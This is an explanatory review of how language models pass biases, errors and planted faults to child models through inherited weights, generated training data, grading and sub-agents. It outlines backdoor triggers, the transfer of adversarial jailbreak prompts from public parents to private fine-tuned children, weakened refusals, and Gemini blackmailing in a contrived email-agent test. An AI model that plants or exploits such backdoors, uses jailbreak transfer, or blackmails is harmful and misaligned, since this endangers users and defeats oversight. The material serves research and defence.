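# How language models pass errors and biases to the specialised models they create

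## In what ways does one language model make others?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. It writes by drawing one token at a time according to these probabilities. Developers now rarely build a model from scratch. They adapt an existing model, or use one to write training material for a new model, mark its practice answers or direct its work. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) says that models increasingly generate training data, evaluate intermediate versions and steer training runs for their successors. The existing model is the parent and the new one is the child (teacher and student in much of the literature). Parents have faults, such as factual mistakes, prejudices and verbal tics, and occasionally a harmful behaviour that somebody added deliberately.

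Suppose a parent wrongly favours one supplier, call it Acme, and a firm uses this parent to make a purchasing assistant. Such a bias is plausible. In the experiments of *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), language models almost always preferred certain brands when the products were otherwise identical, but the preference disappeared once the products differed in quality. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) studied agents, which are models that act through tools such as a web search, and found that they favoured some sources over others that met the user's request equally well.

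### Weights, training and grading

A language model computes its output from its input using numbers called weights, of which a current system has billions. Training sets these weights. An algorithm runs the model on an example from the training data, measures the probability the model assigned to the actual continuation, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that continuation more probable. The longest round of training, pretraining, uses a huge general collection of text. Even Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest models in Alibaba's Qwen family, was trained on about 36 trillion tokens. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, estimates that this took around 10²³ arithmetic operations, far more than a hobbyist or small research group could afford. Such developers therefore usually start from a model that someone else has pretrained, called the base model.

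Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, specialised set of examples. A LoRA adapter reduces how many numbers must be trained. The developer keeps the base model's weights fixed and adds the product of two thin tables, B and A, to a table of weights W. The model then calculates with W + BA, and training changes only B and A. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and thin tables 16 numbers wide, this means training 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. In *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems*, Sharma and Mehta (2025) recommend collecting 10,000 to 50,000 records of successful agent work and training one adapter per cluster of tasks, such as calling software tools or producing structured data.

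In distillation, the child learns to imitate training examples that come from a parent. It can imitate only the parent's finished answers, or it can match the parent's probabilities for every possible next token, which carry much more information. To match the probabilities, training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different.

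Reinforcement learning needs no example answers. The child writes its own attempts, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. A few lines of code can grade mathematics or programming. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes families of specialists made this way, in which developers train one copy of a base model on competition mathematics, another on programming and a third on following instructions. Code can't check whether purchasing advice is good, so the grader for such tasks is often itself a language model, known as a reward model.

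### The four routes

The most direct thing a parent can pass on is its weights, because the child keeps whatever fine-tuning doesn't change. *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) lists five things a child can inherit: the facts its parent holds, its tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens), its associations and opinions, hidden contents such as memorised documents or backdoors, and its licence. The paper's own measurements cover only the tokenizer, and it relies on earlier studies for most of the rest. Câmara also founded a company that develops competing models. The tokenizer evidence is solid, however. Some older tokenizers use ten times as many tokens for a legal text in Amharic as for the same text in English, and a child fine-tuned for Ethiopian customers keeps that disadvantage unless its makers also retrain the input layer. In the purchasing case, the firm fine-tunes the parent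 on its own order forms, but nothing in the forms bears on the choice of supplier, so the assistant still prefers Acme.

A parent can also write the child's training examples. The child may start from quite different weights, so the parent can pass on a fault only through the text, in what the examples assert, what they leave out, or the probabilities behind them. For example, if the parent writes several thousand sample purchasing conversations and Acme wins too many of them, the child learns to treat that as good purchasing. Sharma and Mehta's recipe partly belongs here, since the records they propose to collect are logs of a larger model's work.

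A parent that only grades can pass on a fault through its scores, even if the child never trains on the parent's text. Suppose a child with no bias towards any supplier tries several of them. If the parent gives slightly higher scores to the attempts that chose Acme, training makes those attempts more frequent. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces some of graders' biases to the base models underneath them. *One Bias After Another* (2026) warns that a grader biased towards the style of its own base model can inflate the scores of a child that writes in that style, whatever the quality of the answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) blames training incentives for the growing number of goblins and gremlins in the metaphors of successive GPT models. However, reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the child already produces at least occasionally,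 so a grader's bias towards Acme has no effect on a child that never picks Acme.

A language model can make another through instruction alone, without training it. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, a sub-agent is a separate running copy of the model that does a task and returns only the result, as Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* explains. Users can give each sub-agent its own standing instructions and tools. The agents in *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) launch copies of themselves, which can launch further copies. A fault can come from the wording of the task ("get three quotes, starting with Acme"), the background the parent supplies, or the weights, which the parent and sub-agent share. A wrong result may then corrupt the parent's final answer. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) points to a partial protection. The system discards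 a sub-agent's intermediate work when it returns its result, so a mistake corrected before then does not affect the other sub-agents, though the parent also has less to check.

Real products mix these routes. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a model family from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes domain specialists made by fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. On tasks without an automatic check the model under training also serves as the grader. More than ten specialists then become teachers of a single student. The student writes an answer, each teacher supplies its own probabilities for the tokens in it, and training minimises a weighted sum of the divergences:

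Σ wᵢ · KL(student ‖ teacherᵢ)

where wᵢ is the weight that the developers give to teacher i. If such a student turned out to favour Acme, its makers would have a hard time saying whether the preference came from the starting weights, from one of the teachers, or from the grading that shaped that teacher.

### Accident, bias and sabotage

The kind of fault the parent has matters a good deal. Random errors differ from one child to the next, but once an error has arisen, all the descendants of that child can inherit it. Hintze built tiny language models that write out a program for training the next model, with random token sampling as the only source of variation. Over three generations, 14, 15 and 14 of every 20 offspring programs were exact copies. The others had a few changed characters, and all of these changes were fatal. One program, for example, saved its model under the name "ox.tering.model",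 where it would not be found. When Hintze added inert comments to the program, however, a harmless error in a comment survived, and all 20 children of the altered model carried it.

Systematic biases, such as the preference for Acme, point the same way every time, so asking the model again or asking a sibling model does not expose them. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) compared a fine-tuned version of the open model Olmo-3-7B with its base model. When a bias persisted however the question was framed, the fine-tuned model's answer was more likely to be the one the base model already preferred. Biases that depended more on the framing more often reflected the fine-tuning.

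People also plant faults deliberately. A dishonest sales agent might doctor the training data so that the assistant recommends Acme only for orders above €100,000, and a firm that tested it only on small orders would not notice. Researchers plant faults too, because they need to know exactly which traits the parent model had before they can tell which ones the child inherited. Most of the clearest measurements of inheritance therefore involve strong, artificial traits, and it is an open question how well they apply to the weaker, vaguer biases that ordinary training produces.

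### Measuring one step: gain

Let ten suppliers offer equivalent goods, and count how often each model picks Acme. The parent does so in 50% of cases and the child in 30%. A clean control, meaning a child made in the same way from a parent without the fault, does so in 10%. The gain is the child's excess over the control divided by the parent's excess over the same control:

gain = (30 − 10) / (50 − 10) = 0.5

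The child has inherited half of the fault. A gain above 1 would mean amplification, and a gain of 0 no inheritance.

Without the control, the calculation would give 30/50, or 0.6, which is too high because an unbiased buyer also picks Acme one time in ten. Training can also shift behaviour by itself. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, weakened two teachers' tendency to refuse harmful requests by altering their internal calculations, had them answer harmless questions, and trained students on the answers. They then put 100 harmful requests to every model. Control students, trained on the unaltered teachers' answers, complied with 2% and 6% of the requests, compared with 1% and 4% for the unaltered teachers, so compliance rose slightly even without a faulty teacher.

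Their transfer ratio is close to gain, except that it subtracts the unaltered teacher's rate, not the control student's, from the parent's. For a strongly altered Qwen2.5-7B, the teacher complied with 92% of requests and the student with 60%, a ratio of (60 − 6)/(92 − 4), or 0.61. Under a milder alteration the rates were 23% and 12%, and the ratio was 0.32, whereas dividing the rates without subtracting the controls would give more than half. At the weakest setting the ratio was exactly 1.00, but the altered teacher complied with 5 requests and the unaltered one with 4. König and colleagues rightly call this figure unreliable, and gain is also of little use when the parent barely has the fault.

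A clean control is also much easier to get for training data than for inherited weights. With training data, researchers need an unaltered teacher to answer the same questions. The control for inherited weights would be a base model identical except for the fault, which nobody has outside experiments that plant the fault deliberately.

### Depth and breadth

Gain describes a single step from one parent to one child. People often confuse it with depth, which is what happens to a fault over successive generations, and with breadth, which is how many children of the same parent share the fault.

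How much of a trait survives one generation of training is a poor guide to how much survives many. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to prefer owls, had it continue number sequences, and trained a fresh copy of the base model on the numbers alone. They repeated the last two steps for ten generations, in three separate lineages. The parents named the owl in every test answer, and their first children named it in 55.6%. The untrained base model never named it in 300 tries, so the first step kept about 56% of the preference. If every later step had kept the same fraction, the rate at generation ten would have been about 0.3%, but the measured rate was 21.1%.

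*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces broad family trees among the models on Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish them. The tree of Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, contains 147 models across five generations. IBM's original has eighteen direct children: five fine-tuned versions and thirteen quantizations, which store the weights as less precise numbers to save memory. Only two of the eighteen have descendants of their own. A fault in the original could reach many of these models without passing through many generations.

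If one firm's purchasing assistant sends an extra 20 orders in every hundred to Acme, that firm has a procurement problem. If hundreds of firms run assistants made from the same parent model, Acme's rivals lose those orders at all of them at once, even though the gain is still 0.5 and the depth is still one generation. Using different parent models might not help much, since *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that models' preferences among sources are strongly correlated.

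### How close the experiments come

No published study has tested the full recursive process at scale, with a capable model making specialised models that go on to make others without people in between. Hintze's study comes nearest, but the models that reproduced over many generations had only about 10,000 to 1.2 million weights and could do almost nothing else. With a real language model, Qwen3-0.6B, Hintze measured one generation, in which a child model started from random weights and trained on text sampled from its parent. After training on 2 billion tokens, which took about two days on a rented data-centre processor, the child beat chance on standard tests by roughly a third as much as its parent did. Making a population of 100 better copies would take about four and a half years on a consumer graphics card. Hintze discussed but did not test copying a model's weights and fine-tuning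 the copy, which is the method closest to what developers do.

The rest of the evidence covers only parts of the process. Distillation experiments such as König's measure one step under good controls. The owl lineages span more generations, but with one harmless trait and one base model, and Vo and colleagues chose two of the three parents because an unusually large share of their output passed the filter. Family trees record which models descend from which, but not whether any fault was passed on. Work on sub-agents covers delegation without training. *The Last Remote Sensing Model Built by Humans?* (2026) describes an agent that ran the training itself. It took a line of models for labelling satellite and aerial images through eight generations, the last of them launched, trained and checked entirely by scripts the agent had written. These are image models rather than language models, and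 the results are task scores. Accuracy, measured by the overlap between predicted and true regions, rose from 56.7 to 61.9, but the paper does not count which early errors the later models kept.

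## Which faults does a child keep when it starts from its parent's weights?

A fine-tuned child begins as an exact copy of its parent, including every fault. Training can remove a fault only by changing the weights that produce it, and whether that happens depends mostly on the training examples. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* that weaknesses pass only from parent to child, so one that first arises in a child does not affect the parent.

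### Why fine-tuning leaves so much in place

Imagine a very simple purchasing program that scores each offer by adding up three terms: minus 2 points for every thousand euros of price, minus 1 for every week of delivery time, and plus 3 if the supplier is Acme. The numbers −2, −1 and 3 are its weights. A firm fine-tunes the program on records of past offers that its buyers accepted or rejected. In a program of this kind (a logistic regression), each record changes the weights by

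change in w = −η · (p − y) · x

where x lists the features of the offer (price, weeks, and 1 or 0 for Acme), p is the program's predicted probability that the buyer accepted, y is 1 if the buyer did accept and 0 otherwise, and η is a small step size. If none of the recorded offers came from Acme, the third entry of x is 0 every time. The third weight then stays at exactly 3, whether the firm trains on a hundred records or a million.

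*When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) gives the general version of this argument. Training a linear model changes its weights only in directions that the examples contain. When there are fewer examples than features, the weights always keep their starting values in some directions.

In a language model, the same weights contribute to many behaviours, so training on order forms may disturb behaviours unrelated to order forms. Even so, a good deal survives. Ogawa and colleagues fine-tuned models on one task after another and measured the average log-probability that each model gave to the examples of every task. Fine-tuning raises this average for the examples it uses, and the children inherited the rise from their parents. Across 25 family trees, built from three base models and seven tasks, a method that used only these averages picked a model's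 true parent 74% of the time when it had the original training examples, compared with about 17% for guessing in a tree of seven models. The trees resemble those that would form if models repeatedly created new models, but the researchers chose every task and setting.

Some tendencies may predate training. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) fed random text to untrained transformers, the type of network behind current language models. One network with 1.2 billion weights predicted the same token, out of about 50,000 possible tokens, after 10.2% of the inputs. With a different set of random starting weights, the most common prediction was a different token. Li and colleagues report that traces of these tendencies survive training well enough to distinguish two models that differ only in their starting weights. The effect was very faint in a small model of the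 LLaMA type, and it does no obvious harm.

### Does a biased base make a biased specialist?

The bias transfer hypothesis is the idea that a base model's social biases carry over into the specialised models made from it. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) named and tested the hypothesis in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* and found little support for it. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older language model that fills in blanks in a text, to recognise people's occupations from a set of more than 400,000 online biographies and, separately, to flag toxic comments on Wikipedia discussion pages. Before fine-tuning, they altered the base model by running a debiasing algorithm on it, adding random noise to its weights, or skipping pretraining altogether.

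Debiasing the base model hardly changed the specialised models' biases. However strongly Steed and colleagues debiased the base, the biography classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography used "he" as one whose biography used "she". A version with no pretraining was less accurate but had nearly the same pattern of bias across occupations (a correlation of 0.93). The fine-tuning data explained much more of the bias than the base model did. A 10% increase in the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was associated with a 6.5% increase in the ratio of women's to men's recognition rates. Reducing the base's bias by as much as the debiasing algorithm did for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5% in that ratio.

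In the same year Salman and colleagues found that biases did transfer, though in image classifiers. They trained one to tell cats from dogs using photographs in which the dogs always appeared with people and the cats never did. They then fine-tuned it on photographs without people, and the child's predictions still depended heavily on whether a person was in the picture. They also found that biases they hadn't planted could transfer. Classifiers pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, associate a round yellow shape with tennis balls. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures with no tennis-ball category, the children still reacted to yellow circles. Classifiers trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 did not, so this is one of the few tests of inherited weights with a nearly clean control.

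These results conflict less than they seem to, because the fine-tuning data differed. Steed's biographies contained a lot of evidence about occupations and, indirectly, about gender, so fine-tuning largely replaced the parent's associations between the two with those in the biographies. Salman's fine-tuning photographs contained no people, so they couldn't correct what the parent had learned about people. By the same reasoning, an assistant fine-tuned on hundreds of thousands of real supplier choices would mostly pick up its buyers' habits, good or bad, while one fine-tuned on the layout of order forms would keep its parent's bias towards Acme.

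The amount of fine-tuning data also affects how much of its parent's bias a child keeps. *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning* (2023) reports that image models fine-tuned on the COCO photograph collection kept more of their original biases than those fine-tuned on the much larger Open Images, which could also introduce new ones.

Studies differ on how easily a developer can correct an inherited bias by editing the fine-tuning data. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), who also worked with images, found in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* that fairly small changes were enough, often with almost no loss in performance. Steed and colleagues balanced the numbers of "he" and "she" biographies, but this made almost no difference to the pretrained RoBERTa. Salman and colleagues found that balanced data removed a planted bias when they trained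 every layer of the network, but not when they retrained only the last one.

Correcting the parent first may work better than Steed's results suggest. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reports that a language model given extra training to reduce bias kept the benefit after normal fine-tuning on tasks such as detecting hate speech. Steed's debiasing algorithm instead edited the model's representations of words directly, which is perhaps a shallower treatment.

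### Tests on newer language models

RoBERTa is a poor stand-in for a current assistant. Many of the early studies also measured bias in the base with one test and bias in the child with another, so a weak correlation might only have meant that the tests didn't match. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) used the same measure throughout. The models read sentences containing two occupations and a pronoun, and had to decide which person the pronoun referred to. For each of 40 occupations, the researchers compared how often a model chose that occupation when the pronoun was male and when it was female. The model's bias score was the average gap between the two rates, regardless of which was higher.

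Most of their experiments concern prompting, but they also compared two base models with their instruction-tuned versions, which are fine-tuned to turn a text predictor into an assistant. The bias score fell from 40.9 to 34.1 percentage points for Mistral 7B and from 30.9 to 29.5 for Falcon 40B. The pattern of bias across occupations barely changed, with correlations between the base and tuned versions of 0.99 for Mistral and 0.98 for Falcon.

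Those correlations are weaker evidence of inheritance than they appear. They don't show whether the bias shrank. If instruction tuning had halved the bias for every occupation, the correlation would still be exactly 1. There is also no control comparing unrelated models. Two such models trained on similar internet text would probably both associate nurses with women, so the bias in Mistral's base might correlate well with the bias in Falcon's assistant. Without that comparison, nobody can say how much of the 0.99 comes from the weights. Sivakumar and colleagues make no claim about causes.

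After instruction tuning, Mistral kept 83% of its earlier bias and Falcon kept 95%. In sentences where the grammar makes clear who the pronoun refers to, Falcon's bias fell from 23.9 to 19.2 points, and its accuracy on sentences that contradict a stereotype rose from 61% to 78%. In ambiguous sentences, where there is no right answer to learn, its bias rose slightly, from 38.0 to 39.7. So the training removed many outright mistakes but left the underlying bias roughly unchanged. This agrees with the previous section's comparison of Olmo-3-7B and its base, where the biases that persisted under every framing tended to be ones the base model already had. However, instruction tuning is broad, and a purchasing specialist would normally be made in a further fine-tuning step. These results can't show what happens at that step.

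When models were adapted by prompt alone, which changes no weights, their biases again stayed closely aligned with those they had before, with correlations of at least 0.94 for gender in all four models tested. Prompts that asserted the opposite stereotypes ("all flutists are men") reversed the pattern in Llama 3 8B but not in Falcon 40B.

### Vocabulary and missing knowledge

Ordinary fine-tuning leaves the tokenizer unchanged, so the choice of parent largely determines how many tokens the child needs for text in each language. Câmara counted the tokens in 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 31 languages. The Amharic text needs 3.8 times as many tokens as the English with Qwen 2.5's tokenizer, and 7.7 times as many with DeepSeek-V3's. Customers usually pay by the token, and a model can process only a limited number at once, so a child of either model usually costs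 more to use in Amharic than in English and can take in less of a long document.

No parent's tokenizer is best for every language. OpenAI's o200k tokenizer needs 6.8 times as many tokens for Amharic as for English, a worse ratio than Qwen 2.5's, but only 2.3 times as many for Tamil, where Qwen 2.5's needs 7.5 times as many. Tucano, a Brazilian model with a vocabulary built from Portuguese, needs 1.6 times as many tokens for Guarani as for English, while the best global tokenizer needs 2.1 times as many. Tucano's lower ratio may partly reflect its poor handling of English, which takes over 1.5 times as many tokens as Portuguese. In non-Latin scripts, Tucano replaces up to half of the text with a single "unknown" token, and fine-tuning can't teach a child to read those words because they never reach its weights. These figures come from one legal text and 2023 and 2024 tokenizers, so the exact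 ratios for everyday language may differ.

Gaps in a parent's knowledge are also hard to fill, at least according to Gekhman and colleagues (2024), whom Câmara cites. Models learn new facts slowly through fine-tuning, and as they absorb them they hallucinate more, stating more falsehoods as if they were true. If the parent knows nothing about suppliers in Addis Ababa, training on a list of them might add a new fault, because the resulting assistant could recall some of the list and invent the rest.

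### Weakness to adversarial prompts

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. An adversarial prompt is a request with extra text that gets the model to comply anyway, and attackers who have a model's weights can find such text by automated search. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a firm that fine-tunes a public model is safe from this if it keeps the result private.

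Researchers took eight public chat models with 7 to 13 billion weights and made five children from each by training on two general instruction sets, two programming sets and one set of school mathematics problems. They then searched for adversarial prompts for 100 harmful requests, using only the public parents, and tried those prompts on the children. Prompts found using a child's own parent consistently worked much better than prompts found using unrelated models. The table gives related figures for one basic search method, each showing the average percentage of prompts that succeeded across five children.

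| Parent of the attacked models | Prompts optimised on the child itself | Prompts optimised on its parent | Prompts optimised on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.4 | 24.4 | 40.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 29.6 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 34.8 | 12.4 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 43.8 | 17.2 | 19.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 48.4 | 17.8 | 9.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 59.0 | 30.0 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 7B | 65.0 | 24.4 | 9.8 |
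| Baichuan 2 7B | 70.2 | 39.6 | 21.8 |

The prompts in the last column come from Llama 2 7B and from Vicuna 7B, which is itself a fine-tuned Llama 2. They succeeded 40.2% of the time against the children of Llama 2 7B and at most 21.8% of the time against any other family. Meta released Llama 2 13B alongside the 7B model, but it has separate weights, and the prompts succeeded only 0.6% of the time against its children. The first column shows that the 13B children are somewhat harder to attack in general, but not by nearly enough to explain this gap. Sharing weights seems to matter far more here than sharing a maker.

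DeepSeek is an exception, where the outside prompts did slightly better than the parent's own. Fine-tuning does offer some protection, since an attacker with only the parent was between a third and a little over half as successful as one who had the child.

Tan and colleagues also looked for the source of the weakness. They trained a simple classifier to predict, from the parent's internal activity alone, whether a prompt that worked on the parent would also work on a child the classifier had never encountered. For children of Llama 2 7B, it was right about 75% of the time, even when the unseen child specialised in mathematics and the others did not. This suggests that much of the weakness lies in parts of the parent that very different kinds of fine-tuning leave unchanged. A stronger attack based on this finding succeeded 63% to 89% of the time on average across the eight families, and 52%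 to 64% of the time against LoRA children of two models with 70 billion weights. These are all older models, however, and the experiment covers a single generation.

### Planted backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden response to a particular trigger, like the rule in the previous section that favours Acme only on orders above €100,000. Ordinary fine-tuning data rarely contains the trigger, so little in it weakens the response.

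Salman and colleagues added a small yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet. They trained a classifier on the altered collection, then fine-tuned it on other sets of pictures without the square. When they added the square to test pictures, the children misclassified them more often than the children of a parent trained on the unaltered collection did. The effect was weaker but still present when fine-tuning could change every layer.

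Adding the square to more of the original pictures made the parent more sensitive to it, but had no clear effect on the children. An attacker might therefore need only a few doctored examples, and a backdoor that looks weak in the parent is not necessarily weak in its children. Salman's team removed the backdoor by adding yellow squares at random to the fine-tuning pictures and training every layer, but a firm can only do this if it knows what the trigger looks like.

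This evidence comes from image classifiers much smaller than any current language model. For language models, Câmara cites *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, as evidence that planted behaviour can survive safety training. Safety training is a harder test than fine-tuning on order forms because it is designed to remove bad behaviour.

### When harmless training damages a child

Fine-tuning can also weaken something the parent did well, and the main worry is that the child will become less likely to refuse harmful requests. Programming exercises and arithmetic contain no examples of refusals, and the weights that produce refusals also affect other behaviour, so training can change them by accident.

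In Tan's experiments this damage was small. Parents and children almost never complied with harmful requests made directly, with no adversarial text, and the children of the two Llama 2 models refused every time. But the training was gentle, with one pass through each data set and small steps. König's control students also complied slightly more often than their teachers, a difference too small to separate from chance. Longer or more aggressive training could well do more harm, and neither experiment tested repeated rounds of training.

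A child model that still refuses plain harmful requests can also seem safer than it is. Testing one of Tan's child models with such requests would have revealed almost no problems, even in the Baichuan 2 family, where about 40% of the adversarial prompts found on the parent still worked on the children.

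## What has been seen to pass between commercial models?

Commercial developers rarely publish what goes wrong when they train one model on another's answers. But in 2026, OpenAI traced a verbal habit through several versions of GPT, and Google DeepMind looked for the source of three unwanted traits in Gemini. Nobody had planted these faults, so they are more like ordinary product defects than a deliberately trained preference for owls is, but their origin is also harder to prove.

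### OpenAI's goblins

In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1 was too familiar, and OpenAI began checking the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher there had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked for them to be included in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. This did not seem especially alarming at the time, but a few months later staff and users noticed an even bigger increase with GPT-5.4.

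ChatGPT mentioned goblins mostly in conversations with users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, which instructed the model to be a playful, wise and unapologetically nerdy mentor. These conversations accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The other 97.5% of responses contained the remaining 33.3%, so Nerdy responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

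OpenAI suspected its training because goblins had become more common from one release to the next, although instructions to be playful would produce some odd metaphors by themselves. It used Codex, its programming agent, to compare answers with and without goblins or gremlins that the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to the answers that mentioned the creatures. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets there were, or how much higher the scores were. The percentage could mean 16 datasets out of 21 or 160 out of 210, which would be much stronger evidence.

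This reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present. Yet as mentions of goblins became more common in Nerdy answers during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without those instructions, though from a much lower starting point. This is unsurprising because the same weights produce both kinds of answer.

OpenAI describes a feedback loop with five steps:

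1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers happen to contain a goblin.
3. Goblins become more common in the answers the model writes during training.
4. Developers use some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which is fine-tuning on finished answers.
5. The model trained on these examples produces goblins even more readily.

Up to step 3, the habit stays within one model. At step 4 it can pass to a child model, because developers can also train the next model on the fine-tuning examples. If they leave out the Nerdy instructions, the child may learn to mention goblins in any conversation.

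GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It also mentioned frogs, but most of those uses were legitimate. OpenAI never released GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality, but the model still used "goblin" and "gremlin" more than GPT-5.4 had.

OpenAI measured the concentration of creature words in Nerdy responses, the higher reward for those words, their parallel rise during training and their presence in GPT-5.5's data. It inferred that each of these led to the next, and it is suitably cautious in saying that a rewarded tic "can" spread and that the evidence "suggests" transfer. To confirm that GPT-5.5 learned the habit from its fine-tuning data, OpenAI would have to retrain the model with those examples changed, and it reports no such experiment. It also gives no absolute rates, so readers cannot calculate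 the increase from one version to the next.

People ran every stage of this process, from designing the reward to choosing the data. People also found the fault, through complaints and a researcher's hunch, because test scores hadn't revealed it. If models had made other models without supervision, people would not have had that chance to catch it.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, dropped the reward and removed examples with creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to limit mentions of goblins. OpenAI has not reported how a model trained on the filtered data behaves. Google DeepMind's results suggest that this kind of filtering may be less effective than hoped.

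### Changing Gemini's teacher

Filtering also looked like a natural remedy for Gemini. An earlier Google DeepMind experiment, *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, compared the released versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had only gone through pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. Both scored similarly on a range of safety tests, so the later training, including reinforcement learning, apparently had little effect on safety. The researchers warn that this may not hold for other model families, and the goblins are a likely exception. But if Gemini's faults come from its fine-tuning examples, a developer should be able to find and delete the bad ones.

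In June 2026 the same team published an informal study of why this often fails. It examined three traits that Gemini had after supervised fine-tuning and other models lacked. The first was date confusion, which meant doubting that the year was 2026. The researchers gave the model 800 requests to summarise documents dated 2026 and counted the answers that expressed this doubt. The second was blackmail, measured in a highly contrived test in which an agent handling a company's email can use compromising information as leverage. The third was negative emotion. The researchers repeatedly told the model it was wrong, and another model rated the emotion in its replies from 0 to 10.

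To find out where the traits came from, Google DeepMind changed one ingredient of the training at a time. It took 10,000 random prompts from the fine-tuning data of Olmo 3, an open model that did not show the traits, and trained separate copies of the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on them, each with answers from a different source. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote one set of answers, and two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, wrote one set each. Another set came with the Olmo data and had been written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Because the copies had the same starting weights and prompts, those trained on other models' answers served as controls for the one trained on Gemini's.

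Date confusion and blackmail persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, but not when the other models did. Across the three single-model teachers, students of higher-scoring teachers also tended to score higher. Negative emotion, however, fell when the researchers replaced Gemini's usual prompts with Olmo's, and after that it hardly mattered which model wrote the answers. An Olmo base model trained on the same Olmo data also showed much less negative emotion than Gemini did, which suggests that part of this trait comes from pretraining.

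The students showed less date confusion than their teachers but more blackmail. That looks like fading for one trait and amplification for the other, although the study shows these scores only in charts, without exact figures. Google DeepMind tentatively suggests that a student learns some of its teacher's traits and not others. The researchers think Gemini blackmails largely because it tends to play along with role-play, and blackmail suits the role that the test offers. A student might pick up this tendency from the teacher's answers without learning whatever sometimes stops the teacher from blackmailing. It would then blackmail more than its teacher, even though no answer it trained on was about blackmail. This is a guess that the experiment did not test.

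Olmo's own clean record on blackmail means little, since the model almost never noticed that blackmail was possible, probably because it wasn't capable enough. The comparison between Gemini students mostly avoids this problem, because the student trained on Olmo's data noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than the others. When it did notice, it was the least likely to use blackmail.

### Does this count as subliminal learning?

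In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a teacher's trait from data whose content is unrelated to that trait. Google DeepMind considered this explanation for its results but thinks they count against it, mainly because the known effect depends on the teacher and student having the same starting weights. The traits passed between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash even though the two models had different starting weights.

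The researchers also argue that students that simply absorbed their teachers' traits would not score lower on one trait and higher on another, as these did. This argument is weaker than the one from the difference in starting weights. A different base model can start with a different tendency, and even König's students, which shared their teachers' starting weights, inherited varying shares of a trait. However, the difference in starting weights rules out only the kind of subliminal learning that needs matching weights.

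The remaining explanations are more ordinary. Some answers may contain mild versions of the trait that a filter misses. Or the student may learn from thousands of answers what sort of assistant writes this way, and then behave like that assistant in situations the answers never covered. When Google DeepMind mixed Gemini's and Olmo's answers at random, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share, while blackmail appeared at a smaller Gemini share and varied more between runs. The smooth rise is consistent with many answers each contributing a little, but that could happen under either explanation.

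### Why deleting the bad examples didn't work

Google DeepMind then looked for the answers most responsible for these traits. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date. Date confusion disappeared when the researchers used Olmo's answers for these prompts and Gemini's for the rest, and it returned when they did the reverse. Swapping the answers to the 540 prompts that led either model to role-play had the same effect on blackmail. However, deleting the same prompts from Gemini's data had almost no effect on either trait.

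Suppose a parent model writes 10,000 purchasing conversations, 700 of which involve choosing a supplier. The firm notices how often the parent picks Acme and deletes all 700. The child now has no examples of choosing a supplier, so it has to extrapolate from the other 9,300. The same parent wrote those, and they may use Acme's catalogue for illustrations or treat its delivery terms as normal. If the firm instead has an unbiased model answer the 700 questions, the child gets 700 examples of a fair choice, which can outweigh the hints favouring Acme in the other conversations.

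Google DeepMind similarly suggests that after answers showing a trait are deleted, the student model can still learn the trait from related behaviour in the remaining answers. The company does not know whether the student learns it from mild versions of the trait or from what those answers convey about the general character of the assistant it is imitating.

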